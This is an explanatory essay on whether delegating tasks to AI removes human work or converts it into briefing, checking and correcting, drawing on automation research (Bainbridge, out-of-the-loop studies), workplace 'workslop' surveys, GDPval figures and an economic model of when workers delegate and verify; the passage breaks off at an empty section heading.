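# Does delegating work to AI remove human labour or turn it into supervision?

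## What it means to remove work or turn it into supervision

Delegating work to AI means having an AI system carry out a task while a person stays responsible for the result. For example, an analyst might ask a chatbot to draft a market brief but remain accountable for its figures. People disagree about how this affects the amount of human work, partly because it can change how the analyst's time is used in several ways. The AI may make an hour of the analyst's work unnecessary. The analyst may instead spend that hour reading the draft, or skip the reading and leave the mistakes for the next person who opens it. A manager may also fill the freed hour with other work.

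In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts with the same AI model and the same job. Each has to produce a page of figures from three companies' filings, which would take 90 minutes without AI. One analyst checks the AI's draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes.

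The careful analyst saves 56 minutes, and that work does seem to have been removed, since the brief is right and nobody will have to return to it. The hasty analyst saves another 28 minutes, but two wrong figures are now in circulation, and somebody will spend time on them later or, worse, act on them. Lijo calls it the "stopwatch view" to measure the saving by time alone, and argues instead for a ledger that sets the minutes saved beside the errors still in the finished work.

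### Briefing, checking and correcting

Supervision is the human work that remains after delegation. It consists of briefing the AI, checking whether its output is right (also called verification) and correcting mistakes. The careful analyst spent all 34 minutes on supervision.

The idea of supervising automated work predates chatbots. In *Automation*, which covers factories, aircraft and hospitals, the engineer Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) applied an earlier five-stage version of that scheme to people who work with AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out many steps of a task between human instructions. They watched 19 experienced software developers each spend about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects,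 then asked them to draw how they had supervised the agent. From this they identified seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets.

Most of these activities fit the three parts of supervision. Planning is briefing, monitoring and reviewing are checking, and developers correct by instructing the agent again or fixing the code themselves. Updating assets, which means writing down recurring guidance for reuse, is briefing done in advance. Waiting is the exception, because whether it counts as labour depends on whether the developer can do something else in the meantime. The study shows what supervision consists of but provides little evidence of how much there is. However, it found that some developers passed part of the supervision to other agents, so the human share of checking can also vary.

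*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines "delegation" more broadly, to include a transfer of authority and responsibility along with the task. The narrower meaning, which covers only the task, suits a question about labour because a person who still has to answer for the result has a reason to check it.

### Four things that can happen to the labour

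Work is *removed* when nobody does it any more and nobody needs to. For example, few people re-add a column that a spreadsheet has summed. Sheridan's claim that automation "has not replaced people and never will" is plainly too strong for single tasks, though it may hold for whole factories and cockpits.

Work is *turned into supervision* when the person stops writing and instead briefs the AI, reads its output and fixes it. This can take less time than the original task, or more, and it can be harder. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation tends to leave people the difficult parts. A single task can be partly removed and partly turned into supervision. Of the careful analyst's 90 minutes, 56 were removed and 34 became supervision.

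Work is *moved to someone else* when a colleague, manager or customer finds the AI's errors and deals with them. In offices the best-known form is "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't. The coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees about it. *Why People Create AI "Workslop"—and How to Stop It* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that 41% could recall receiving a specific instance that affected their work, and 53% admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. According to Fortune (2025), just under half of workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers or others above them.

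Recipients said they spent nearly two hours on each instance of workslop. This widely cited figure overstates how much labour moved to them, because a colleague's report takes time to deal with even when it is written without AI. Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp scientist, explains in AB Magazine's *Stop the workslop* that the two hours are about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender had not used AI. All of these figures also rely on people's memories, which favour annoying cases.

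Time saved by AI is *refilled* when more tasks take it up, so the worker is as busy as before and produces more. Niederhoffer and colleagues describe something similar in companies that cut budgets, merged roles and asked staff to take on more tasks. But in their account the overload comes first and drives people to send poor AI work, so it is weak evidence that employers refill the time AI saves, even if that is likely.

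### Counting the minutes

A short formula covers the first two outcomes:

**human time per delegated task = briefing + checking + (chance of failure × time to redo)**

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, briefing an AI to do it takes 5, and checking the result takes 15. If one result in four is so bad that the person has to redo the whole task, delegating takes an average of 5 + 15 + (0.25 × 60) = 35 minutes, which saves 25 minutes per task.

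Delegating saves time as long as the failure rate stays below two thirds. At exactly two thirds, redoing failed work takes 40 minutes on average, which with the 20 minutes of briefing and checking adds up to the original 60. So an AI that fails more often than it succeeds can still be worth using. Even an AI that never failed would leave the 20 minutes of briefing and checking, so the work could go at most three times as fast unless someone shortened one of those steps.

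The formula is deliberately crude, treating checking as perfect and every failure as a total loss. If a bad draft takes 20 minutes to repair instead of 60 to replace, the average drops to 25 minutes. If the person instead repeats the briefing and checking until a draft passes, with the same three-in-four chance each time, the average is about 27 minutes.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had other professionals compare AI output with an expert's without being told which was which. On 220 of these tasks, the expert needed 404 minutes on average, and a reviewer needed 109 minutes to assess a piece of work. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, produced its version about 90 times faster than the expert, and graders preferred it 39% of the time. After counting the time to review GPT-5's work and fully redo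 the other 61%, the speedup falls from 90 times to 1.12 times.

The older GPT-4o, with a 12.5% win rate, had a speedup of 0.87, so an expert who tried it first would have lost time. Reviewing the output took 27% as long as doing the job by hand, which means a model had to win a little more than 27% of its comparisons to save time.

The 1.12 speedup is probably too low even for 2025. It counts every draft that failed to beat the expert's as useless, though other graders most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts "acceptable but subpar". On the other hand, the tasks came fully specified, so the figure leaves out the time people spend on briefing. Lijo reworked the figures without assuming how long a failed draft takes to fix, and could conclude only that the speedup was between 1.12 and 3.56. Models have improved a great deal since, which moves the speedup towards the top of that range but doesn't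 raise the top by much. If a 404-minute task takes 109 minutes to review, even an instant and flawless model gives a speedup of only 3.7 unless people check faster or check less.

### Skipping the check

Checking less is easy. Here is the 60-minute task again, a hundred times over, supposing that people who work by hand or check every output let no errors through:

| How the worker does 100 tasks | Worker's hours | Wrong results passed on |
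|---|---|---|
| By hand | 100 | 0 |
| Delegates and checks everything | 58 | 0 |
| Delegates and checks nothing | 8 | 25 |

Delegating without checking, the bottom row, takes the least time up front, but whether it saves time overall depends on how long a wrong result takes to sort out for the person who ends up with it. Compared with doing the work by hand, it saves 55 minutes per task and lets through an average of a quarter of an error, so it comes out ahead only if an error takes less than 220 minutes to sort out. Lijo calls this threshold the break-even defect cost. The fairer comparison is with delegating and checking. Skipping the check then saves only 30 minutes per task, and the threshold falls to 120 minutes.

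Some errors, such as a clumsy sentence in an internal email, cause well under two hours of trouble. Others can't be undone, which is why Tomašev and colleagues list financial trades and database deletions among the actions that call for stricter control. They also point out that the cost of checking varies. Software can verify a formal proof automatically, while open-ended research needs expensive human oversight.

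Suppose the failure rate falls from 25% to 1%. The check still takes 15 minutes but rarely finds anything, and skipping it is a mistake only if an error would take more than 26 hours to fix. For many office tasks, the check would then be unnecessary, and dropping it would remove work in the full sense. A time record shows five minutes both in this case and in the reckless one, so distinguishing unnecessary checks from neglected ones requires knowing the error rate and how long an error takes to fix.

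Research on automation has terms for poor checking and misplaced trust. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. *Automation bias* is trusting a machine's advice, or the absence of an alert, over other available evidence, as when an analyst sees a different number in the filing but keeps the AI's.

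*Over-reliance* is accepting wrong AI output that the person could have rejected. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also counts delegating decisions that a person shouldn't have delegated. *Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task. By that standard, it may be sensible to accept output from the AI with the 1% failure rate without checking it, and a mistake to reread every line.

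Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, and the workslop survey shows why the distinction is useful. People who knowingly send colleagues poor AI work rely on the AI without overtrusting it, mostly, they say, because they feel overstretched. Better information about the AI's error rate would do little to change their behaviour.

### One task, a working week and a payroll

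Suppose every minute of the saving is real. It still doesn't follow that anyone works less, or that anyone loses a job.

If twelve people each do forty one-hour tasks a week, the team completes 480 tasks in 480 hours. If delegation with proper checking cuts each task to 35 minutes, the same tasks need 280 hours. The firm could then have all twelve work about 23 hours a week, keep seven on full weeks and let five go, or find more work. If the number of tasks rises by about 71%, to 823, all twelve work forty hours again and total labour is unchanged. If the number doubles, the firm needs fourteen people. The time per task is 35 minutes in every case, so even a trial that measured it perfectly would not show what happens to hours or employment.

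Whether total labour falls depends mostly on how much more of the work customers want once it is cheaper. If labour is the only cost and the firm passes on the whole saving, the price falls by 42%, and total labour stays the same if customers keep spending the same amount. If they want only a fixed number of briefs, hours or jobs shrink.

Errors that reach clients complicate the count further. If the same firm checked nothing, one person could brief the AI on all 480 tasks in a week, and 120 wrong results would go out to clients. At two hours each, sorting them out would take the clients 240 hours, or a week's full-time work for six people. The firm would record eleven jobs gone, but the work would still take seven people across the firm and its clients, as many as if the firm had checked everything.

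The wait for a finished piece of work doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to the labour in it. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an office where people review AI drafts and errors that slip through can come back as rework. How long a task waits there depends on the average human time per task, how much that time varies, and how busy the people are. Delegation makes the time vary more. In the running example, every task took 60 minutes by hand, but now three in four take 20 minutes and the fourth takes 80. Suppose tasks arrive at random and a manager adds enough of them to keep one worker busy 90% of the time, as before. The standard queueing formula then gives an average wait of 244 minutes before work on a task starts, down from 270. That is a drop of about 10%, while the labour per task has fallen by 42%.

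## Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people a harder job

The idea that automation turns work into supervision comes largely from research on power stations, chemical plants and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983) gave the idea its most influential form in *Ironies of Automation*, arguing that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on the person who looks after it. Strauch (2018), in a retrospective of the same title, places the paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Operator errors had contributed to the accident, and managers, designers and regulators wanted to remove operators from such systems altogether. Bainbridge helped explain why removing them could make matters worse.

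### What the operator is left with

A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. Mostly, the operator has to check that the automatic system is working and take over, or call somebody more experienced, when it isn't.

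Taking over from an automatic controller requires practice. Bainbridge gives the example of moving an industrial process from one steady level to another. An experienced operator does this smoothly with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the process swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner. When the process starts to swing, that operator also can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy. People usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but their skills have declined from lack of practice.

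People who monitor an automated plant lack an up-to-date picture of what it is doing. Operators who controlled a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly must act without that preparation. Bainbridge suspected that the monitors of the early 1980s were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills.

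Watching an automated system is harder than it sounds, because after about half an hour people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a 1987 case in which a Northwest Airlines crew took off from Detroit with the wing flaps and slats wrongly set. The crew hadn't checked the settings by hand, and the warning system they relied on had failed. Only one person on board survived. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure they pay attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

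Even with better alarms, the operator would struggle to check the computer's decisions. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge asks how human judgement can be good enough to check a decision if it wasn't good enough to make it, and she calls the operator's job "an impossible task". That is too strong as a general rule, since some answers are much easier to check than to find, but it fits a controller that makes many decisions a second.

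Bainbridge's argument doesn't imply that automation increases the total amount of work. A plant could replace ten operators with one and leave that one with a worse job, and her argument would still hold. She gives no staffing counts, but she cites one study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

### The remedies

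Bainbridge recommends that a system shut down automatically when something fails, if shutting down is simple and cheap. Failures that develop within seconds, as they can in a nuclear reactor, also need an automatic response. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues against building the plant.

People can still handle slower failures if they stay in practice. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator sessions if managers would dismiss that idea. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general problem-solving strategies.

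Bainbridge also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine in this way. The pilot learned of the trouble only when the autopilot itself failed, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge argues that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient.

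These remedies use up some of the labour that automation saves, because practice takes hours that a count of minutes per task doesn't include. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the systems that need intervention least often may need the most operator training.

### Out of the loop

Part of this argument is that people who have handed control to an automatic system are slower to notice that it has failed and worse at taking over. Later researchers named this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Strauch recounts an early experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected failures better than people who monitored an automated one.

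In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tied the problem to a loss of situation awareness. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, summarise situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and thinking ahead. Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to recommend a choice, and varied how much control the person kept. Then the system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. They probably lost awareness because they had stopped working on the problem and were only taking in information about it.

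Kaber and Endsley tested whether dividing the work differently between person and computer would help. They had 30 students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, at ten levels of automation from fully manual to fully automatic. Students cleared the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They did less well when they and the computer both generated strategies. They missed the most boxes under fully manual control.

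A later analysis pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved performance while the automation worked but worsened it when people had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The drop in performance seemed most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

It isn't clear how well the effect carries over to experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, found no sign of it among expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study hadn't properly tested the effect. So the evidence is better for simple laboratory tasks than for complex professional work, the kind that matters most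 for delegation to AI.

### From control rooms to chatbots

Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues argue in *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) that knowledge workers are moving from producing things to evaluating them, as pilots and plant operators did earlier. The paper reviews early studies of people using generative AI, focusing mainly on programmers using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types.

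Their reasoning starts from situation awareness. People who write something themselves know why each part is there and have some idea where a mistake might be. If an AI writes it, they have to work this out from the finished product. Some programmers had no intuition about where a bug in AI-written code might be, and ended up restructuring or abandoning the code. The amount of output makes this harder. When programmers were faced with many suggestions, they looked for familiar keywords and structures instead of reading closely.

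Briefing Copilot and correcting its output also took effort. Some users wrote detailed comments just to steer it, then spent time deleting them. The most successful users broke a problem into very small tasks that Copilot could handle, but breaking it up was the more demanding part, and Copilot couldn't help with that. This is close to Bainbridge's point that automation leaves the hard part of the work to people. In one comparison, programmers with Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers with ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish.

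That result is about an early tool, and today's AI agents can plan a large task and run their own tests. Simkute and colleagues also set out to explain why people lose time with AI, so their examples don't show how often it happens, and they acknowledge studies in which people gained. The point about awareness should last longer, because even a much better model leaves its users with work they didn't do themselves. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find experimental support for moving people towards specifying, verifying and overseeing work, but say the shift is barely visible in labour-market data.

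There is also good reason to expect supervising a chatbot to be easier than supervising a reactor, because a draft doesn't change while someone checks it. An analyst who has lost track of the argument can stop and work it out again from the filings, whereas an operator would have needed half an hour in the control room to understand the state of the plant. Bainbridge herself concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it. This advantage shrinks when an AI agent acts on live systems, for example by sending emails or changing a database, because a mistake may have taken effect before anyone reads about it.

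Errors have also been frequent. Someone who finds a mistake in every fourth draft has a reason to keep checking and gets regular practice at fixing mistakes, much as frequent alarms keep a plant operator in practice. But this protection weakens as models improve. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes this as the "automation conundrum": the more reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about what is going on and the less able they are to take over. AI errors are also often hard to spot, whereas Bainbridge said that systems should fail obviously. Simkute and colleagues cite evidence that AI tools introduce subtle bugs that a human programmer wouldn't.

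Software can do some of the checking. A programmer can run tests on AI-written code, and an accountant can have a spreadsheet compare an AI's totals with the ledger. Where a good test exists, the person doesn't have to follow how the AI reached its answer, which avoids Bainbridge's "impossible task". But somebody has to decide what to test, and checking that code runs won't show whether it solves the right problem.

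### Lifts, telephone exchanges and payroll

A sceptic can fairly point out that much automation did not end in anxious supervision. Passengers now press a button in lifts that attendants once drove, exchanges automatically connect calls that operators once connected at a switchboard, and software calculates wages that clerks once worked out by hand. Almost nobody supervises the individual rides, calls or calculations.

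People still maintain these systems, so Bainbridge could defend her claim that "there will always be a substantial human involvement with automated systems". But each use takes very little labour. Suppose a lift makes 15,000 trips and needs two hours of a technician's time each month. That is about half a second of human work per trip, whereas an attendant would have been there for the whole ride.

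Greater reliability can make up for worse supervision. Suppose a system makes one error in 100 uses and its supervisor catches nine errors in ten. Over 10,000 uses, ten errors get through on average. If the system improves to one error in 10,000 uses and the supervisor, now bored, catches only one in five, the average falls to 0.8. The results are better despite the worse supervision, unless the remaining errors do far more damage.

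But reliability can't be the whole explanation, because autopilots are very reliable too and airlines still employ pilots. It also matters how easily somebody notices a failure, and what happens next:

| Automated task | Who or what detects a failure | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Lift ride | The passenger or a safety sensor | The lift stops |
| Telephone connection | The caller, within seconds | The caller hangs up and redials |
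| Payroll arithmetic | A comparison of totals, or the employee | The firm corrects the pay |
| Flight on autopilot | The pilots, if they are paying attention | The pilots have to keep the aircraft flying |
| AI-drafted client brief | Anyone who compares it with the filings | A correction, or a bad decision by the client |

In the first three rows, checking takes almost no effort, often because the customer would notice a failure anyway, and the harm is usually limited. A lift could kill its passengers, so engineers had to limit the harm with brakes and door locks that stop it when something goes wrong. Bainbridge uses an aircraft in flight, by contrast, as her example of a system that people must stabilise because they can't shut it down. Her recommendations depend on how often and how fast a system fails and how much it costs to stop. These conditions largely explain why lifts no longer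 have attendants but aircraft still have pilots.

By the same reasoning, supervision should shrink fastest for AI tasks that have good automatic tests and mistakes that can be undone, such as converting file formats. It should last longer for a client brief, because checking it means going back to the filings, and the client may act on a wrong figure before anyone finds it. Unlike someone using a lift, the user of a general-purpose model has to decide how much checking each task needs, because the same model does both kinds.

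Briefing an AI also differs from pressing a floor button or dialling a telephone number, which gives the machine all the information it needs. An analyst who wants a market brief has to explain which companies matter, what the client already knows and what the brief is for, and may discover some of this only on reading the first draft. Better models can infer more of it, but an analyst who hasn't yet decided what the brief should say still has to work that out, even if the AI never makes a mistake.

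## A model of when workers delegate and how much they check

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, models a worker who decides which tasks to give an AI, and how carefully to check the results, by weighing the benefits against the drawbacks. The worker knows exactly how reliable the AI is and dislikes getting things wrong, but in some cases still delegates everything and checks nothing, which leaves the employer worse off.

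### Two choices and two abilities

The worker chooses d, the probability of delegating a task to the AI, and s, the effort spent checking the AI's output. Both range from 0 to 1. When d is 0, the worker does every task without the AI and has nothing to check.

Workers differ in two abilities. *Execution efficiency*, written β, is how little effort they need to do the task themselves. *Verification reliability*, written α, is how well they find AI errors for a given amount of effort. A worker can have one without the other. For example, an analyst can write quickly but be bad at spotting a wrong figure in someone else's draft.

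The detection function φ(s) is the chance that a worker who puts in effort s notices an error when there is one. A worker who puts in no effort finds nothing, and each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before because the obvious mistakes turn up first. In the paper's main example, φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs). At an effort of 0.5, a worker with α = 1 catches half the AI's errors and a worker with α = 0.1 catches 9% of them.

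A task can succeed in three ways. The worker does it by hand and gets it right, the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and successfully redoes it. If p_w is the worker's chance of getting a task right and p_a is the AI's, then:

**chance of success = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w**

The cost has matching parts. Doing the task by hand costs C_w. Delegating it costs C_a to run the AI and C_v(s) to check the output, plus C_w again whenever the check finds an error:

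**cost = (1 − d)C_w + d[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w]**

For a delegated task, this is close to the earlier formula for human time, except that the worker redoes only the failures the check catches. The main example sets C_a to zero, which assumes briefing takes no time and makes delegation look somewhat better than it is.

The worker gains from each success, loses from each failure and bears the full burden of the effort. The employer has more at stake in whether the task succeeds but is affected by only part of that burden. It judges the worker by results and doesn't control how much the worker delegates or checks.

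### Why the worker delegates everything or nothing

For any fixed level of checking, the worker's overall benefit is a straight line in d. A sloping line is highest at one of its ends, so the best choice is to delegate nothing (d = 0) or everything (d = 1). The tasks are identical, so if delegating one benefits the worker, delegating the next adds the same benefit.

That leaves three ways of working: by hand, delegating with checking, and delegating without checking. A tiny difference in ability can change which one a worker chooses. With the paper's default numbers, a worker who is poor at checking is indifferent between working by hand and delegating unchecked when β is 0.72. Before AI, an employer would have struggled to tell apart two such workers just either side of this point. With AI, the slightly more efficient one does the task by hand and is worth about 7.1 to the employer, while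 the slightly less efficient one accepts whatever the AI produces and is worth 4.9.

Among workers who delegate anyway, checking starts at zero and grows gradually with α. It can jump instead if a little checking is useless, for example when an analyst must read most of a filing before anything in the draft looks wrong. Huang and colleagues also show that the switch to delegation becomes smoother if heavy reliance on AI carries a small extra penalty, or if tasks vary in difficulty. Most real jobs mix easy and hard tasks, so workers who delegate everything should be rarer in practice than in the basic model.

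### The same AI in different hands

In the default case, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The employer gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, and it counts only 30% of the worker's effort against its payoff. Huang and colleagues picked these numbers to make the effects visible, and the units are arbitrary.

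Doing the task by hand takes effort of 5(1 − β), so a worker with β = 0.5 spends 2.5. The employer's value from that worker is then 0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 12 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75 per task. Here is the same worker with different levels of checking ability, each making the choice that suits them best:

| Worker (β = 0.5) | Checking effort | Average redoing effort | Total effort | Success | Value to worker | Value to employer |
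|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, no AI | – | – | 2.50 | 75% | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| Strong checker (α = 1) | 0.68 | 0.51 | 1.19 | 80% | 4.03 | 8.48 |
| Middling checker (α = 0.3) | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 71% | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| Weak checker (α = 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |

All three workers with AI delegate every task, because even unchecked delegation leaves them better off than working by hand. The strong checker catches 58% of the AI's errors and does better than either the person or the AI would alone. On a task that takes an hour by hand, this worker spends about 16 minutes checking and an average of 12 minutes redoing failed work. Delegating removes about half of this worker's labour and turns the rest into supervision, and both sides gain.

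The weak checker now does no work, but the share of wrong results has risen from 25% to 35%. Per task, the worker gains 1.10 and the employer loses 1.85. In a time record, this would look like the best result.

The middling checker is the case I expect an employer to miss. This worker spends more effort on checking than on anything else but catches only 23% of the errors. The employer would still have been better off without the AI, and breaks even only when α reaches about 0.37. Employers therefore learn little from knowing that staff check AI output unless they also know how many errors staff find.

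AI can also change which workers an employer values most. A slow worker with β = 0.2 is worth 6.3 when working by hand, just under the employer's minimum standard of 6.4 in the paper. If that worker is a strong checker, delegation raises their value to 8.1, which is more than the 7.5 that someone who could do the task by hand with no effort would be worth. Delegation lowers the value of the weak checker in the table from above the standard to well below it.

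### Why not checking can be rational

The first bit of checking gives the weak checker a benefit of only 0.56 per unit of effort, so it isn't worth doing. The same checking would give the employer a benefit of 1.31 at a cost of 0.30. Their incentives differ because the difference between success and failure is worth 26 to the employer but only 14 to the worker, who also bears the full effort. If they had the same stakes and costs, giving the worker access to AI could never make the employer worse off.

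The weak checker over-relies on the AI despite knowing that it fails on 35% of tasks, so their trust is perfectly calibrated. This result does not depend on laziness or any of the psychological causes of weak checking. Ordering this worker to check harder would not solve the problem. At the maximum effort of 1, they would catch 17% of the AI's errors and be worth about 5.7 to the employer, which is less than the 6.75 from working by hand.

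The basic idea predates this model. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes over-reliance as "the result of a strategic choice", in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. On that view, an AI's explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes the answer easier to check, so an explanation that takes as long to follow as doing the task shouldn't help.

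Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They expect the cost of automating work to fall much faster than the cost of verifying it, because verification depends on human time. Firms would then profit from using unverified AI output while other people bear much of the risk. The incentive is plausible, but the forecast depends on verification staying expensive. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can check AI reliably, since the two may share blind spots, but this is less of a concern for work that software can test.

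### When a better AI lowers quality

An efficient worker who is a poor checker (β = 0.75, α = 0.1) does the task by hand when the AI gets 65% of tasks right, and is worth 7.1 to the employer. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker starts delegating without checking, and that value falls to 6.2 because the AI is still right less often than the worker, who got 75% of tasks right by hand.

The worker switches to delegating once the AI's success rate passes 66%, but the employer loses from the switch until the rate reaches about 74%. Above that, both are better off. The weak checker in the table was already delegating, so any improvement in the AI helps. At a success rate of 72%, the employer does as well when that worker delegates without checking as it did when the work was done by hand, although the AI is still slightly less accurate than the person.

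Mistaken beliefs make the loss larger. If the efficient worker thinks the AI has improved to 70% when it is still at 65%, the worker delegates and the value drops from 7.1 to 4.9.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* had already presented a simpler model with a similar result. A recruiter sees the AI's assessment of a candidate and can find the right answer for certain by spending a fixed amount of effort. If that effort is as undesirable to the recruiter as a 10% chance of error, the recruiter looks closely only when the AI is less than 90% sure. Mistakes happen only when the AI is neither useless nor perfect, because the recruiter always looks closely if the AI is useless, and a perfect AI is never wrong.

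Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Some had an AI that was about 85% accurate and others had one that was about 75% accurate, and all were told how accurate theirs was. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate. The difference came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, which fits the model if they did well without help.

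*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides good evidence on the other side. Participants judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when it rated it equally likely to be true or false, but spending less time made their own information only slightly less precise. They lost more accuracy by trusting their own judgement too much, and would have done better to follow the AI when it was confident.

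Removing people from those confident cases and leaving them only the uncertain ones saved labour and raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.9% in this experiment. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. For a leading model of mid-2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that involving people adds almost nothing to accuracy on this task. A better AI can lower quality, but how often it does depends on whether people can still improve accuracy.

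### What an employer can do about it

Huang and colleagues analyse several remedies besides a better AI, including training. Training could bring the weak checker up to the employer's standard of 6.4 by raising α from 0.10 to 0.32. Raising β from 0.50 to just over 0.72 would also meet the standard, but the worker would then go back to doing the task by hand. Across the range of workers they examine, improving α is usually cheaper, but this assumes that a unit of either ability costs the same to teach, which nobody has measured.

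Another remedy is to give the worker a larger share of the benefit from success, such as a bonus of 1 unit from the employer for each successful task. With this bonus, a weak checker with β = 0.71 stops delegating and works by hand, and the employer's value rises from 4.9 to 6.3 after paying the bonus. The weak checker with β = 0.5 doesn't change behaviour, so the employer pays the bonus and gains nothing. A bonus can therefore work well, but only for workers who are already close to changing their behaviour.

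The employer can also pay workers directly for checking. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort, workers with β = 0.5 start to check at an α of about 0.14 instead of 0.18. The weak checker, whose α is 0.10, still doesn't check. This remedy also requires a way to observe real checking. Paying people for the minutes a draft is open on their screen would have the same weakness as the written logs that Bainbridge criticised.

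Time pressure works against all of these. When Huang and colleagues cap the effort available for each task, some workers who would have done the task by hand no longer can, and those who are poor at checking delegate without checking the result. An employer could cause this unintentionally by filling the time AI saves with more tasks.

### What the model leaves out

The model covers one worker and one task at a time. Abilities stay fixed, so nobody loses skill through lack of practice or gets better at checking with experience. It also assumes that a worker who catches an AI error has the usual 75% chance of then getting the task right. In practice, the tasks an AI fails are often hard for people as well. If the strong checker succeeded on only half of them, with the same effort, overall success would be 75%, no better than working by hand. An extension of the model lets difficulty vary and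 still produces both gains and losses, but it assumes that among tasks of equal difficulty, the worker is just as likely to succeed on those the AI failed.

Checkers in the model also never reject a correct answer, although real ones do, as the paper's radiology example shows. Huang and colleagues took data on clinicians reading chest X-rays with and without AI, and estimated the model's parameters for one clinician. This clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when working with AI. The AI alone did so in 36.8%. Huang and colleagues dropped the cases in which the clinician had overruled a correct AI.

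The recorded time per case was longer with AI than without. It became shorter only after subtracting an estimate of the time spent using the interface and entering answers. The paper reasonably presents the exercise as a demonstration of how to fit the model to data, but it isn't evidence that AI saved this clinician any labour. The model mainly shows that unchecked delegation can follow from ordinary incentives. Trials and workplace records are needed to establish how common it is.

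### Longer chains, more tasks and new tasks

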